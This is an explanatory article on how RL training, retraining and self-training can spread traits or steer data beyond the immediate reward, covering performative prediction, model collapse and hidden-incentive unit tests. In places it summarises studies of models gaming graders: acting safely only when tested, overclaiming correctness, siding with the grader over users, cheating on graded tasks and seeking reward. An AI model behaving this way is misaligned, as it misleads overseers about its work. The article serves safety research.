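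This makes the sycophancy result a different kind of hitchhiking from the one in the simulation, where the trait had no part in earning the reward. Here the habit behind the trait earned reward at once, so it is a case of ordinary short-term optimization with a bad side effect. (In deployed chatbots the users' approval can be part of the reward itself, which gives sycophancy a more direct way to spread.)

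The third experiment measured features inside a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B, as it trained on grade-school word problems. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, supplied 32,768 candidates. Soubki and colleagues picked 15: the five most positively correlated with correct answers before training, the five most negatively correlated, and five with almost no correlation. They trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, so a feature's score for a given text couldn't change and the transmission term was zero.

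Over 20 updates, the first group generally rose, the second generally fell and the third stayed near its starting level. The correlation between the change calculated from the Price equation for each update and the observed change was 0.98.

The correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds, because calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after the update. The "prediction" therefore uses the model whose trait level it is predicting. Since the equation is true by definition when transmission is zero, the correlation mainly shows that the samples are good enough to estimate its terms. Soubki and colleagues say the equation accounts for changes but doesn't forecast them. A forecast would also need a rule for how ω and its correlation with the trait will change during training.

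Most of the change in the features happened by about the third to fifth update, while the model's accuracy kept improving after that. A feature's initial correlation with correct answers predicted the direction in which it would change, but not how much or for how long.

The accounting is still useful for safety because other traits can spread unnoticed while the score rises. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested language models in four environments with hidden shortcuts, such as behaving safely only in situations that look like tests, or overclaiming that an answer is correct. In some cases the shortcut became more common while the normal performance score held steady or improved. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove.

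Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an output has an unwanted trait. But engineers can only penalize traits they have thought to measure.

### Growth that the reward didn't cause

A positive selection term doesn't prove that training selected the trait for its results. If a random update happened to favour replies with the offer to continue, the covariance for that update would also be positive. A trait that spread by luck would also count as hitchhiking, because the definition requires only that the covariance not average out to zero over the run.

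Simple models by the research group Geodesic show how this can happen. In one, an agent has three actions, two equally good and one worse. Training pushes each action up in proportion to its advantage (how much better than average it is) times how often the agent takes it. The two good actions have the same advantage, so the more common one gets the bigger push. If the agent takes one 30% of the time and the other 20%, the first gets a push 1.5 times as large. Geodesic prove that the ratio between the two good actions' frequencies keeps growing as long as the agent sometimes takes the worse action, even though both earn the same reward.

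When the two good actions start out equally likely, which one the agent comes to favor depends on chance. Training uses a limited sample of the agent's actions, and whichever good action appears more often in the first few updates tends to stay ahead. Geodesic's simulated runs started out the same but ended very differently, and smaller batches and larger learning rates widened the differences.

This makes long-run pressure harder to test for. Repeating the chatbot's training several times would show whether a habit had spread by luck. But if 60% of replies contained the offer at the start, it could spread in every run even if its effect on users three months later played no part. A better check would be to start some runs with the offer in only 20% of replies. A habit that grows only because it is common should shrink in those runs relative to equally good alternatives, while one that training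 favours for its results should still grow.

An agent can first learn the behavior that starts out more common, even when another earns more reward. In another of Geodesic's models, an honest approach to a task succeeds 80% of the time and a cheat always works. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the agent learns the honest approach first and switches to cheating only after many more updates. With small batches, the agent in some runs happens to try the cheat early and learns it straight away.

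Training can also make good behaviour rarer if the model seldom tries it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained language models on games in which a familiar key usually works but a hammer is sometimes the better choice. When the models tried the hammer often enough, training improved their decisions and closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the untrained model and the best possible policy. When they hardly ever tried it, training kept rewarding the key, and the already small probability of choosing the hammer fell by between a quarter and a half. A behaviour that pays off only in the long run has the same problem, since training can't reinforce it until the model does it.

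### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Two models can also give the same outputs for different reasons. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. In Geodesic's model of the same problem, two motives lead to identical behaviour in training. The motive that is more common at the start comes to dominate, and the training scores don't show which one it is.

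One such motive is wanting the reward itself. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy mathematical model, loosely defines a reward-seeker as an AI model that habitually reasons about how to get reward, across many kinds of task, and acts on that reasoning. A model could in principle score well without doing this, by memorizing a good action for every situation in its training.

The essay's toy model divides the attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. If p is the share that do, then

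expected reward = p × (skill when reasoning about reward) + (1 − p) × (skill otherwise)

Training makes the model use reward-seeking more often when its skill at reward-seeking is greater than its ordinary skill. Both skills improve with practice, and each improves faster the more the model uses it. On a single kind of task, reward-seeking can come to dominate in two ways. It may work better from the start, provided the ordinary skill doesn't catch up too fast, or it may start level and improve more quickly.

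Training on more kinds of task favors reasoning about reward over ordinary skills if that reasoning carries over between tasks and the skills don't. Working out what a grader will accept could help with both a coding exercise and a history essay, whereas a trick for sorting lists helps only with the coding. Suppose, for illustration, that developers divide 100 updates equally among ten kinds of task, and every update multiplies the odds of a useful habit by 11/9. A trick that works on one kind of task gets ten useful updates and grows from 1% to 7% of outputs on that task. A habit that carries over fully gets all 100 and grows from 1% to nearly all outputs. If the developers had used all 100 updates on the trick's one kind of task, the trick would have spread just as far there.

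In the essay's simulations, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more task types it needs to win. The relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the number of task types needed by about the same factor.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The Price equation records how much a trait changed, while this framework is meant to identify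 which pressures changed it, which developers would need to know to intervene.

The prediction depends on how well reward-seeking carries over. *Physics of RL* assumes that it carries over at least as well as ordinary skills and gives better results on average. It also assumes that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't improve the reward-seeking approach, an assumption the essay calls probably unrealistic. Commenters added that reasoning about reward may have drawbacks the model leaves out, and that arithmetic carries over well too. Varied training should favour anything that is useful almost everywhere, and most such things are harmless. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* finds hope in the same logic, suggesting that if mechanisms that are simple and useful throughout training are the most likely to develop, developers could try to make good traits useful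 throughout training.

Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each of them that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided more with the grader, so reinforcement learning had strengthened that tendency, at least in that run.

The other experiment suggests that a trained habit can spread to situations that show signs of grading without spreading everywhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts how Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model also cheated on other graded tasks. But on requests unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It would do such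 things only if the prompt said that it was being graded and a grader was clearly visible.

### Why accumulation is not foresight

A trait can rise from 50% to 88% over ten weekly updates even though no part of the process accounts for effects ten weeks ahead. Each week's ω depends on that week's ratings and the model at that point. The first ten updates would be the same even if the offer to continue were going to drive away half the users in week eleven.

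Reward-seeking may take thousands of updates to spread, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting reward only on the current episode. We can't tell from how long such motives took to develop whether they will come to extend past the episode.

If a trait shows in the text, its later consequences can matter only by changing ω in some later update. A company changes ω directly when it chooses each quarter between two equally used versions. If their outputs never overlap, everything written by the version it keeps gets an ω of 2, and everything written by the version it drops gets 0. If the company chooses by three-month retention, ω depends on retention.

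The weekly ratings can also come to favour the offer, though more slowly. Suppose that in January half the users like the offer and give replies containing it a thumbs-up 70% of the time, while the other half dislike it and do so 50% of the time. Everyone gives plain replies a thumbs-up 60% of the time. Both kinds of reply then average 60%, so the January ratings favour neither. But if the offer brings back mainly the people who like it, they might make up three-quarters of the users by April. Replies with the offer would then average 65%, against 60% for plain ones, and the April updates would make the offer more common.

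## What happens when models are retrained on a world they have changed

By April, the chatbot's own replies have changed who rates it. This is auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining on the newest data, whatever caused the change. When the model itself caused it, each new version changes the data again. In simple cases one can calculate the end result of this loop, and it often differs from the outcome a long-run optimizer would reach.

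### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank that predicts an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The main tool is the distribution map, D(θ), which takes a model's parameters θ and gives the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. Deploying the same model twice must give the same distribution, so the basic version leaves out effects that build up slowly, such as a habit users form over months.

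Write Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data D. Each round of retraining then finds the model with the lowest loss on the data that the last one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

Perdomo and colleagues use the term repeated risk minimization for training each new model to minimize loss on the data that resulted from deploying the previous one. A model is performatively stable if retraining this way returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)), the loss on the data that results from deploying the model itself. The definition of stability holds the data fixed while comparing candidate models, whereas the definition of optimality lets the data change with each candidate.

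Their biased coin example can be restated with a video site. Suppose the site predicts a 50% click rate for both cooking and news videos, and people then click on cooking videos 70% of the time and news videos 30% of the time. The site gives more prominence to videos with higher predicted click rates, so every 10 points of prediction above 50% raise the real rate by 2 points, and every 10 points below 50% lower it by 2.

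The first retrained model predicts a 70% click rate for cooking videos. That prediction raises the real rate to 74%, so the next version predicts 74%, the one after that predicts 74.8%, and the predictions settle at 75%. At that point people click as often as the model predicts, so further retraining doesn't change the prediction.

The optimal model predicts 83.3% for cooking videos, but people then click on only 76.7% of them. Its forecasts for news are too low by the same amount. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.183 compared with 0.188. Exaggerating makes its forecasts less accurate as estimates of the click rates, but it also moves those rates further from 50%, which makes individual clicks easier to predict.

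In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) split the loss of a deployed model into two parts, which correspond to learning (fitting the current data better) and steering (changing the data so that it is easier to predict). If the site switched from the stable model to the optimal one, the error on current data would rise from 0.188 to 0.194, but once viewers responded and the data changed, the error would fall to 0.183. Retraining compares candidates only on the current data, so it would reject the optimal model.

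Repeated retraining fails the test of sacrifice because it doesn't give up present score for later score. The click rate climbed from 70% to 75% over several rounds and would return to 75% after a disturbance, so the loop is an optimizing system in Flint's sense. But its target is the stable model, and no version was chosen for its effect on later data. A feedback loop can therefore run for years and move steadily in one direction without any long-horizon optimization.

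Retraining doesn't always converge, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data moves when the model changes, β how strongly the gradient of the loss responds to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its best point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the video example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each round.

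Retraining can fail to converge. Suppose a traffic app predicts the chance of a jam on a road, and drivers avoid the road if the prediction is 50% or more and crowd onto it otherwise. A model trained when the road is clear predicts 0%, which causes a jam. The next model is trained on that jam and predicts 100%, which clears the road again, so retraining alternates between the two predictions forever. No prediction is stable, but a prediction of exactly 50% is optimal.

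### Why a stable model can still do harm

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close together under certain conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this guarantee can be too loose to be useful, and that a stable model can have the highest loss of any model once deployed.

In one version of their example, the data is a single number z that always equals 0.8θ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. For any fixed z, the best model is θ = z, so retraining from θ = 1 gives 0.8, then 0.64, and approaches 0. The loss after deployment is −0.3θ², which rises from −0.3 to −0.19 to −0.12 and approaches 0, the worst possible value. Each retrained model is the best one for the data it was trained on but performs worse after deployment than the model before it.

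Low loss doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, because the loss measures only accuracy. Suppose a borrower would default 5% of the time at the bank's lowest rate, and every point of predicted risk adds three-quarters of a point of real risk through higher interest. Repeated retraining would raise the prediction from 5% to 8.75%, then to 11.6%, and eventually close to 20%. By then about one in five such borrowers would default, as predicted, and the bank's records would contain no sign that the risk was once a quarter of that. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

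In this example, a model that took its own influence into account would treat borrowers better. It would minimize squared error by predicting no risk at all, after which 5% default. But if the borrowers' starting risk is 20%, the stable prediction is 80% and the optimal one is 100%, after which 95% default. In both cases the optimal model cuts the squared error from 0.16 to 0.05 compared with the stable model, but it lowers defaults in the first case and raises them in the second. A model is therefore not guaranteed to be safe, whether or not it optimizes for long-run outcomes.

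### When the model's influence is strong

The convergence result of 2020 applies when a model's influence on its data is weak. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies cases where that influence is strong. The main example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes those with high predictions. Watch time then consists of a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality, and feedback proportional to the prediction.

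The training loss is the squared error plus a penalty δ times the square of the prediction, which discourages large predictions. With αf* as the stable signal, β as the strength of the feedback and fₜ as the current prediction, Hardt proves that retraining gives

fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ) / (1 + δ)

Take a video with a stable signal of 1 and a first prediction of 0:

| Round | Feedback 0.5, no penalty | Feedback 1.5, no penalty | Feedback 1.5, penalty 1 |
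|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 8.13 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 113 | 1.89 |
| Long run | Approaches 2 | Grows without limit | Approaches 2 |

Retraining converges from any starting point if the absolute value of the feedback is less than 1 + δ. A large enough penalty δ therefore makes retraining converge however strong the feedback is.

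The penalty also changes the stable prediction. At feedback 1.5 with no penalty, the only stable prediction is −2, which is an impossible watch time, and retraining moves away from it. With the penalty, the prediction settles at 2, half of the actual watch time of 1 + 1.5 × 2, or 4. The model still ranks videos correctly, because a video with a stable signal of 3 rather than 1 would settle at 6 rather than 2. Hardt shows that a platform that only needs the ranking can also rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size each round, which works for any strength of positive feedback.

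Hardt draws the optimistic conclusion that retraining will eventually settle on quality even if a click depends 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. In the formula, feedback of 0.9 halves the remaining error about every seven rounds. With weekly updates, removing 90% of the error would take about five months.

The conclusion is less reassuring if promotion helps some items more than others, which Hardt's mathematics allows, because the ranking can then reverse. With a penalty of 1, a video with a signal of 1 and feedback of 1.5 settles at 2, while a video with a signal of 3 and no feedback settles at 1.5. The "stable signal" is also whatever part of the outcome the model doesn't influence, so a headline's compulsive pull would count as much as an article's quality.

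Two retraining steps are enough to calculate how strong the feedback is. In the last column of the table, the prediction rises by 0.5 and then by 0.375. The ratio of the second change to the first is 0.75, and multiplying it by 1 + δ, which is 2, gives the feedback of 1.5. The update rule then gives the stable signal. This method works before the predictions have settled, but only if the signal and the feedback stay the same between rounds. If users' tastes change, the ratio reflects both that change and the feedback.

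Engineers could use a measurement like this to find out how much a deployed model changes its own data, but not whether training favours the change. At feedback of 0.9, a mistake in the first model still affects predictions twenty rounds later, even though each round of training fits the model only to the latest data.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Economists met this problem long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that publishing an economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate the forecast. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer in 1954. They showed that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast, called a fixed point, will still come true after it is published.

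Repeated retraining may have several possible long-run outcomes. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) imagines a machine that people consult about the future, so its answers help shape what happens. The worry is that rewarding a system for accurate predictions gives it an incentive to steer events toward whatever is easiest to predict.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The example assumes a response curve, which gives the true chance of a run for each published forecast, with three fixed points. If the newspaper prints 10%, 60% or 90%, that is the true chance.

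Repeated retraining on this curve ends at 10% if the first forecast is below 60%, and at 90% if it is above. The process favours neither the better outcome nor the worse one. A forecaster that maximized its expected score under squared error would instead forecast a 100% chance of a run, which would make the true chance 94.6%. That forecast is off by 5.4 points, but it scores best because a near-certain run is easier to predict than any other outcome the forecaster could bring about.

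Squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who can't influence the outcome scores best on average by reporting its real belief. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails when forecasts can influence the outcome. For every strictly proper rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point in which some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless that forecast is at the edge of the possible range. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

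*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier essay, explains the same result with a betting market. A trader holds many shares that pay out if a candidate wins. Buying more shares at a slight loss can still be profitable overall if it makes the win more likely, because it raises the value of the shares the trader already holds. The price then no longer reflects what the trader believes.

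The safety concern is about oracles, proposed AI systems that would only answer questions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a dead human is more predictable than a live one. It proposes a zero-sum competition between several predictors, so that none of them gains an advantage by making the world more predictable. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) would have the oracle report a set of values, so that it doesn't choose between self-fulfilling answers. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) develops scoring methods under which repeated retraining leads to stable and optimal estimates, though its assumptions may be hard to justify in practice.

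### What stop-gradients do

Retraining and score maximization give different results because of a stop-gradient in the update. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity as fixed when calculating a slope, even if it depends on the parameters.

At the video site's stable prediction of 75%, the slope of the loss is zero if the calculation treats the click rate as fixed. If the calculation includes viewers' response to a higher prediction, the loss still falls as the prediction rises, and training would keep raising the prediction to 83.3%. Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that when a stop-gradient makes the calculation treat the outcome as fixed, training leaves a forecast unchanged only if it is a fixed point.

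Ordinary training on observed outcomes has this stop-gradient built in. The software treats each outcome as a fixed number, so gradient descent moves the forecast toward the outcome without accounting for any effect the forecast had on it. This is a good reason to doubt that a model trained only to match past data will learn to steer outcomes.

Treutlein and Hudson describe several ways that steering can return. Policy gradients reinforce whatever scored well, including forecasts that scored well because they changed the outcome. Learning to estimate the score of each possible forecast has the same effect. An outer loop that chooses between learning algorithms by their total loss can also have this effect, and Krueger and colleagues tested this possibility in simulation.

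The chatbot's Sunday update resembles a policy gradient update more than the training of a forecasting model. It can therefore favour replies that steer the user, such as by changing their mood so that they give a thumbs-up, but only over the short time between the reply and the rating.

A performatively optimal model accounts for the data it produces once deployed, but this may be only one round ahead. If users change gradually over many rounds, a model could be optimal in this sense and steer its next batch of data very effectively without accounting for its long-run effect on users.

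### Language models trained on earlier models' text

Language models change their future training data because people publish what the models write, and developers train later models on it. In 2024, Shumailov et al. and Alemohammad et al. reported that repeated training on model output can degrade a model, an effect now called model collapse. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) summarize the effect as rare content disappearing, variety declining and output moving toward degenerate forms.

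Much of this is drift in the strict sense, meaning random change due to sampling. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyzes it for simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. If a word makes up a share p of the text, the chance that a new batch of M words doesn't contain it is (1 − p)ᴹ. A word that appears once per batch on average has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next one. If each batch completely replaces the last, and the model gives zero probability to words it hasn't seen, a word missing from one batch cannot return.

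In the simplest version, which counts only single words, a word's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next. Rare words disappear because a small share can reach zero by chance, not because any pressure acts against them. Population geneticists use the same equations for rare gene variants in a small population.

Hardt calculates that, with unlimited data and a perfect fit, a model trained only on its predecessor's output would be identical to its predecessor. Collapse comes from finite samples and imperfect learning.

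Real data makes the loop much more stable. Suppose a fraction λ of each training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh, high-quality text. Hardt shows that each round multiplies the gap between the model's word probabilities and those of the fresh text by λ. With only 10% fresh text, λ is 0.9, and 35% of the original gap remains after ten rounds. Fresh text can also bring back a word that was missing from an earlier sample.

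The gap can still disappear eventually if the fresh share falls over time, as long as it doesn't fall too fast. The gap disappears if the share goes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but half of it remains forever if the share goes 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

Developers often keep old data and add to it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that accumulating data can prevent collapse, since the original human text stays in the pool. But Hardt's formulas show that keeping everything also slows the correction of early errors. If 10% of each round's additions are fresh, halving an early error takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. Replacing the old data each round would halve it about every seven rounds. These figures leave out sampling error, so they describe how quickly the effect of the starting point fades, not how well rare words are preserved.

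### When someone chooses what to keep

Besides drift, the outcome depends on how people and software filter text before anyone trains on it. Riis compares two kinds of publication. In descriptive publication, agents publish whatever text they generate. Even if they look several words ahead as they write, the public text settles into a state where looking ahead no longer helps, because short-range word statistics can produce all its longer patterns. In normative publication, a filter selects for quality, correctness or novelty, and longer patterns that those statistics can't produce can survive indefinitely.

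Filtering also has drawbacks. Riis ran the loop on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction with a filter that suppressed words likely to lead to a dead end a few words later. The text stayed within familiar three-word patterns for longer, but it became more repetitive. A filter that keeps only finished proofs or working code also removes the failed attempts from which a later model might have learned to search.

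Guo and colleagues tested filtering on real language models. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each with about seven billion parameters, over ten generations, with 50,000 passages in each. Every generation started from the same base model, so changes could pass down only through the text. They kept all the passages in one condition, a random 70% in another, and the best 70% in a third. A larger model judged which passages were best, using tasks such as answering questions from the passage.

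They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, as in "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student". Without a filter, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The score also rose and fell when the starting text was already highly regular, so the early rise wasn't just the removal of noise. Quality filtering sustained the score but random filtering didn't, so the effect depends on how the discarded text is chosen.

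Short experiments can also mislead, because researchers who stopped after three generations would have seen the early rise and concluded that self-training makes language more systematic.

People filter text too, and their preferences can change in response to the models. Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, cites evidence that words favoured by ChatGPT became more common in spontaneous speech after its release. The best-known example is "delve", whose use rose and then fell in several categories of podcast. People may have started avoiding it because it sounded like AI, but later models also used it less, so we can't tell from the data which caused the fall. If avoidance was the cause, the feedback changed from positive to negative, which a calculation that assumes constant feedback would miss.

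Filtering training data can also extend the optimization horizon. If developers train on code that passed its tests, only results from the first few minutes affect what the next model learns. Training instead on code still in use after two years can spread habits that make software easy to maintain, even though each gradient update only trains the model to predict the next token.

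## Simulations in which short-sighted learners act for later reward

Developers can lengthen the optimization horizon on purpose, for example by training only on code that is still in use after two years. They can also lengthen it by accident, even when the objective counts only the immediate reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) published the first tests for this accidental lengthening in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They placed very simple learners in simulated worlds where an action that lowers the immediate reward makes the next step easier, then changed the training method but kept the objective the same.

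### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can gain by steering its users as well as by learning about them. Krueger and colleagues use three terms for a learner's incentive to steer, or to do anything else that raises its score:

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the score.
- It is revealed to a learner if that learner, with enough capacity and training, would come to behave this way more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden.
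- It is pursued if the learner actually behaves this way.

Suppose some types of user are harder to predict than others. Driving those users away would improve a recommender's accuracy, so an incentive to do so exists whatever algorithm the company uses. The incentive stays hidden from an algorithm that gets no information about how its recommendations affect which users return. Adding an outer loop that compares recommenders after a month may reveal it. Even then, the recommender might not pursue the incentive, perhaps because it is hard to predict which recommendations put people off, or because changing the interests of the users who stay improves accuracy more.

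A learner's failure to pursue an incentive therefore doesn't prove that the incentive was hidden, since the learner may have been too weak or the training too short. Krueger and colleagues made their test worlds so simple that any learner to which the incentive was revealed should also pursue it. They call these worlds unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of software. A learner passes if it doesn't act on the incentive. Causal diagrams can show which incentives are present, and the unit tests are meant to show which of them a particular algorithm will act on.

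### Two small worlds

In the prediction test, the learner repeatedly predicts two numbers, A and B, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers vary randomly around zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, A is exactly zero on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 for B adds about 0.25 to the current expected loss and removes A's variance from the next one. If that variance is above 0.25, the learner can lower its average loss by always predicting just over 0.5 for B.

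The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that the agent plays against its own previous action. The rewards are:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating on the same step. But cooperating adds 1 to the next step's reward, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −1/2. The agent can't see its previous action, and its policy is a single probability of defecting. Carlsmith's game of giving and taking has the same structure with larger stakes.

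The discount factor is 0, so an agent that follows its objective will defect. The experimenters want the agent to defect, despite the term's negative connotation, because an agent that ignores later reward has no incentive to change its own future inputs.

Plain learners passed both tests. Ordinary training has a built-in stop-gradient, so it never connects a bad prediction of B with A becoming easier to predict. In the dilemma, the agent trained with REINFORCE, a plain policy gradient method, almost always ended up defecting.

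### Copying the best learners

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a 2017 method that trains many learners in parallel. After each interval of a set number of steps, it ranks the learners, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts training settings such as the learning rate. Because it copies the learners' parameters as well as their settings, the method can select a habit directly. Krueger and colleagues ranked learners only by their score on the last step of each interval.

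With this addition, learners often failed both tests. Failures were more common with large populations, of up to 1,000 learners, and with short intervals.

In the dilemma, an agent that cooperates with a steady probability p gains an average of p per step from its past cooperation, loses p/2 from its present cooperation, and loses a fixed 1/2. Its average reward is (p − 1)/2 per step, which rises with p. Agents that cooperate more therefore tend to rank higher, and copying them makes cooperation more common. The inner loop pushes every agent back toward defecting, since defecting earns more on any given step. Short intervals allow more rounds of copying and leave the inner loop less time between them. Large populations are more likely to contain a few agents that happen to cooperate a lot, and one round of copying can raise the share of such agents from 20% to 40%.

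The chatbot company's outer loop is far weaker than this. The company compares two versions four times a year, with about thirteen weekly updates between comparisons.

Cooperation grew here as the selection interval shrank, although longer intervals should normally increase long-run pressure. The two are compatible because shortening the interval also increased the number of selection rounds. A separate control gives cleaner evidence that a longer span of selection was enough to make a myopic learner act for later reward. Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to raise the total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, because only then could the total include both the reward given up by cooperating and the benefit that followed.

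Copying, however, produced some cooperation even with an interval of one step, when agents are ranked after every step on that step's reward alone. This can happen because an agent's latest reward depends on its previous action, and agents mostly repeat their actions. In an example adapted from the paper, five agents are cooperating and earning 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so a copy of it replaces one of the cooperators. On the next step, the new defector earns 1/2 because the agent it replaced had cooperated there a step earlier, but the original defector drops to −1/2. One step later, both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, and the copying begins to replace the defectors.

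### When cooperation only looks better

This correlation between past and present actions can affect a learner that has no outer loop. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the reward from each action, called a Q-value, and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Krueger and colleagues set it to give future reward no weight and to act at random 10% of the time. Each Q-value was the plain average of all the rewards that had followed its action.

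Suppose a share q of the agent's actions repeat the one before. A defection then follows another defection with probability q and earns −1/2, and otherwise earns 1/2. A cooperation follows another cooperation with probability q and earns 0, and otherwise earns −1. The averages are

defecting: q × (−1/2) + (1 − q) × 1/2 = 1/2 − q

cooperating: q × 0 + (1 − q) × (−1) = q − 1

When q is 1/2, past and present actions are unrelated, and defecting appears better by 1/2, its true advantage. Once q exceeds 3/4, cooperating appears better. At 0.9, the estimates are −0.4 for defecting and −0.1 for cooperating. This happens because the agent mostly cooperates just after it has already cooperated, so the average reward for cooperating includes a benefit that came from the previous action.

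In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time, and the cooperation persisted when the experimenters ran the five for 50,000 steps instead of 3,000. In a larger set of 30 runs, which included those five, 10 agents ended up mostly cooperating. But the experimenters had started each agent as if it had just cooperated, and had given it one invented memory of defecting after a defection and earning −1/2. Without a start of this kind, the agent always learned to defect.

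In the cooperating runs, both Q-values hovered around −0.07. Given the reward table, this implies that about 93% of cooperations followed a cooperation and about 57% of defections followed a defection. At those rates, the agent would cooperate about 86% of the time, as observed in the experiments. The balance corrects itself because when defecting has the higher Q-value, the agent defects several times in a row, and every defection after the first earns −1/2. This lowers the Q-value for defecting until cooperating has the higher one again.

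A theoretical result explains why the agent hovers instead of settling. As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarizes it, Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that learners of this type can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that still looks best by the values it gives rise to. Steady cooperation isn't ratifiable here, because if an agent almost always cooperated, its rare defections would earn about 1/2 more than cooperating.

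This result is weaker evidence of long-run optimization than the outer-loop result, since it needed a special start and even then appeared in only a third of the runs. But the effect is harder to rule out by inspecting the settings, because the delay that the correlation can bridge depends on how long a learner keeps the same habit, which no discount factor limits.

### Moving learners between worlds

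Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping to prevent this behaviour. With N learners and N copies of the world, each learner moves to a different copy after every step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive, which raises a rival's score instead of its own. If N is larger than the number of steps between rankings, no learner returns before the next ranking to a world it has affected. The chatbot company could do something similar by giving each group of users a different version every week, so that no version collects ratings from the people it brought back.

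In the unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners, and every Q-learning agent learned to defect. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping cuts the path from an agent's actions to its own later rewards, so the success of swapping confirms that the behaviour depended on that path. It doesn't show whether selection over a longer span or correlation between actions caused the behaviour, because both require the learner to be exposed to the effects of its earlier actions. The outer loop led to cooperation only when T was above 1, which is better evidence for selection over a longer span.

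### A simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network predicts which article the user will click, and the service puts one type of article at the top. They programmed users to become more interested in whatever topic the service shows them, and more likely to return if they like the top article. Some recommenders trained only on predicting clicks. Others also had an outer loop that, every 10 steps, replaced the least accurate of 20 recommenders with a copy of the most accurate.

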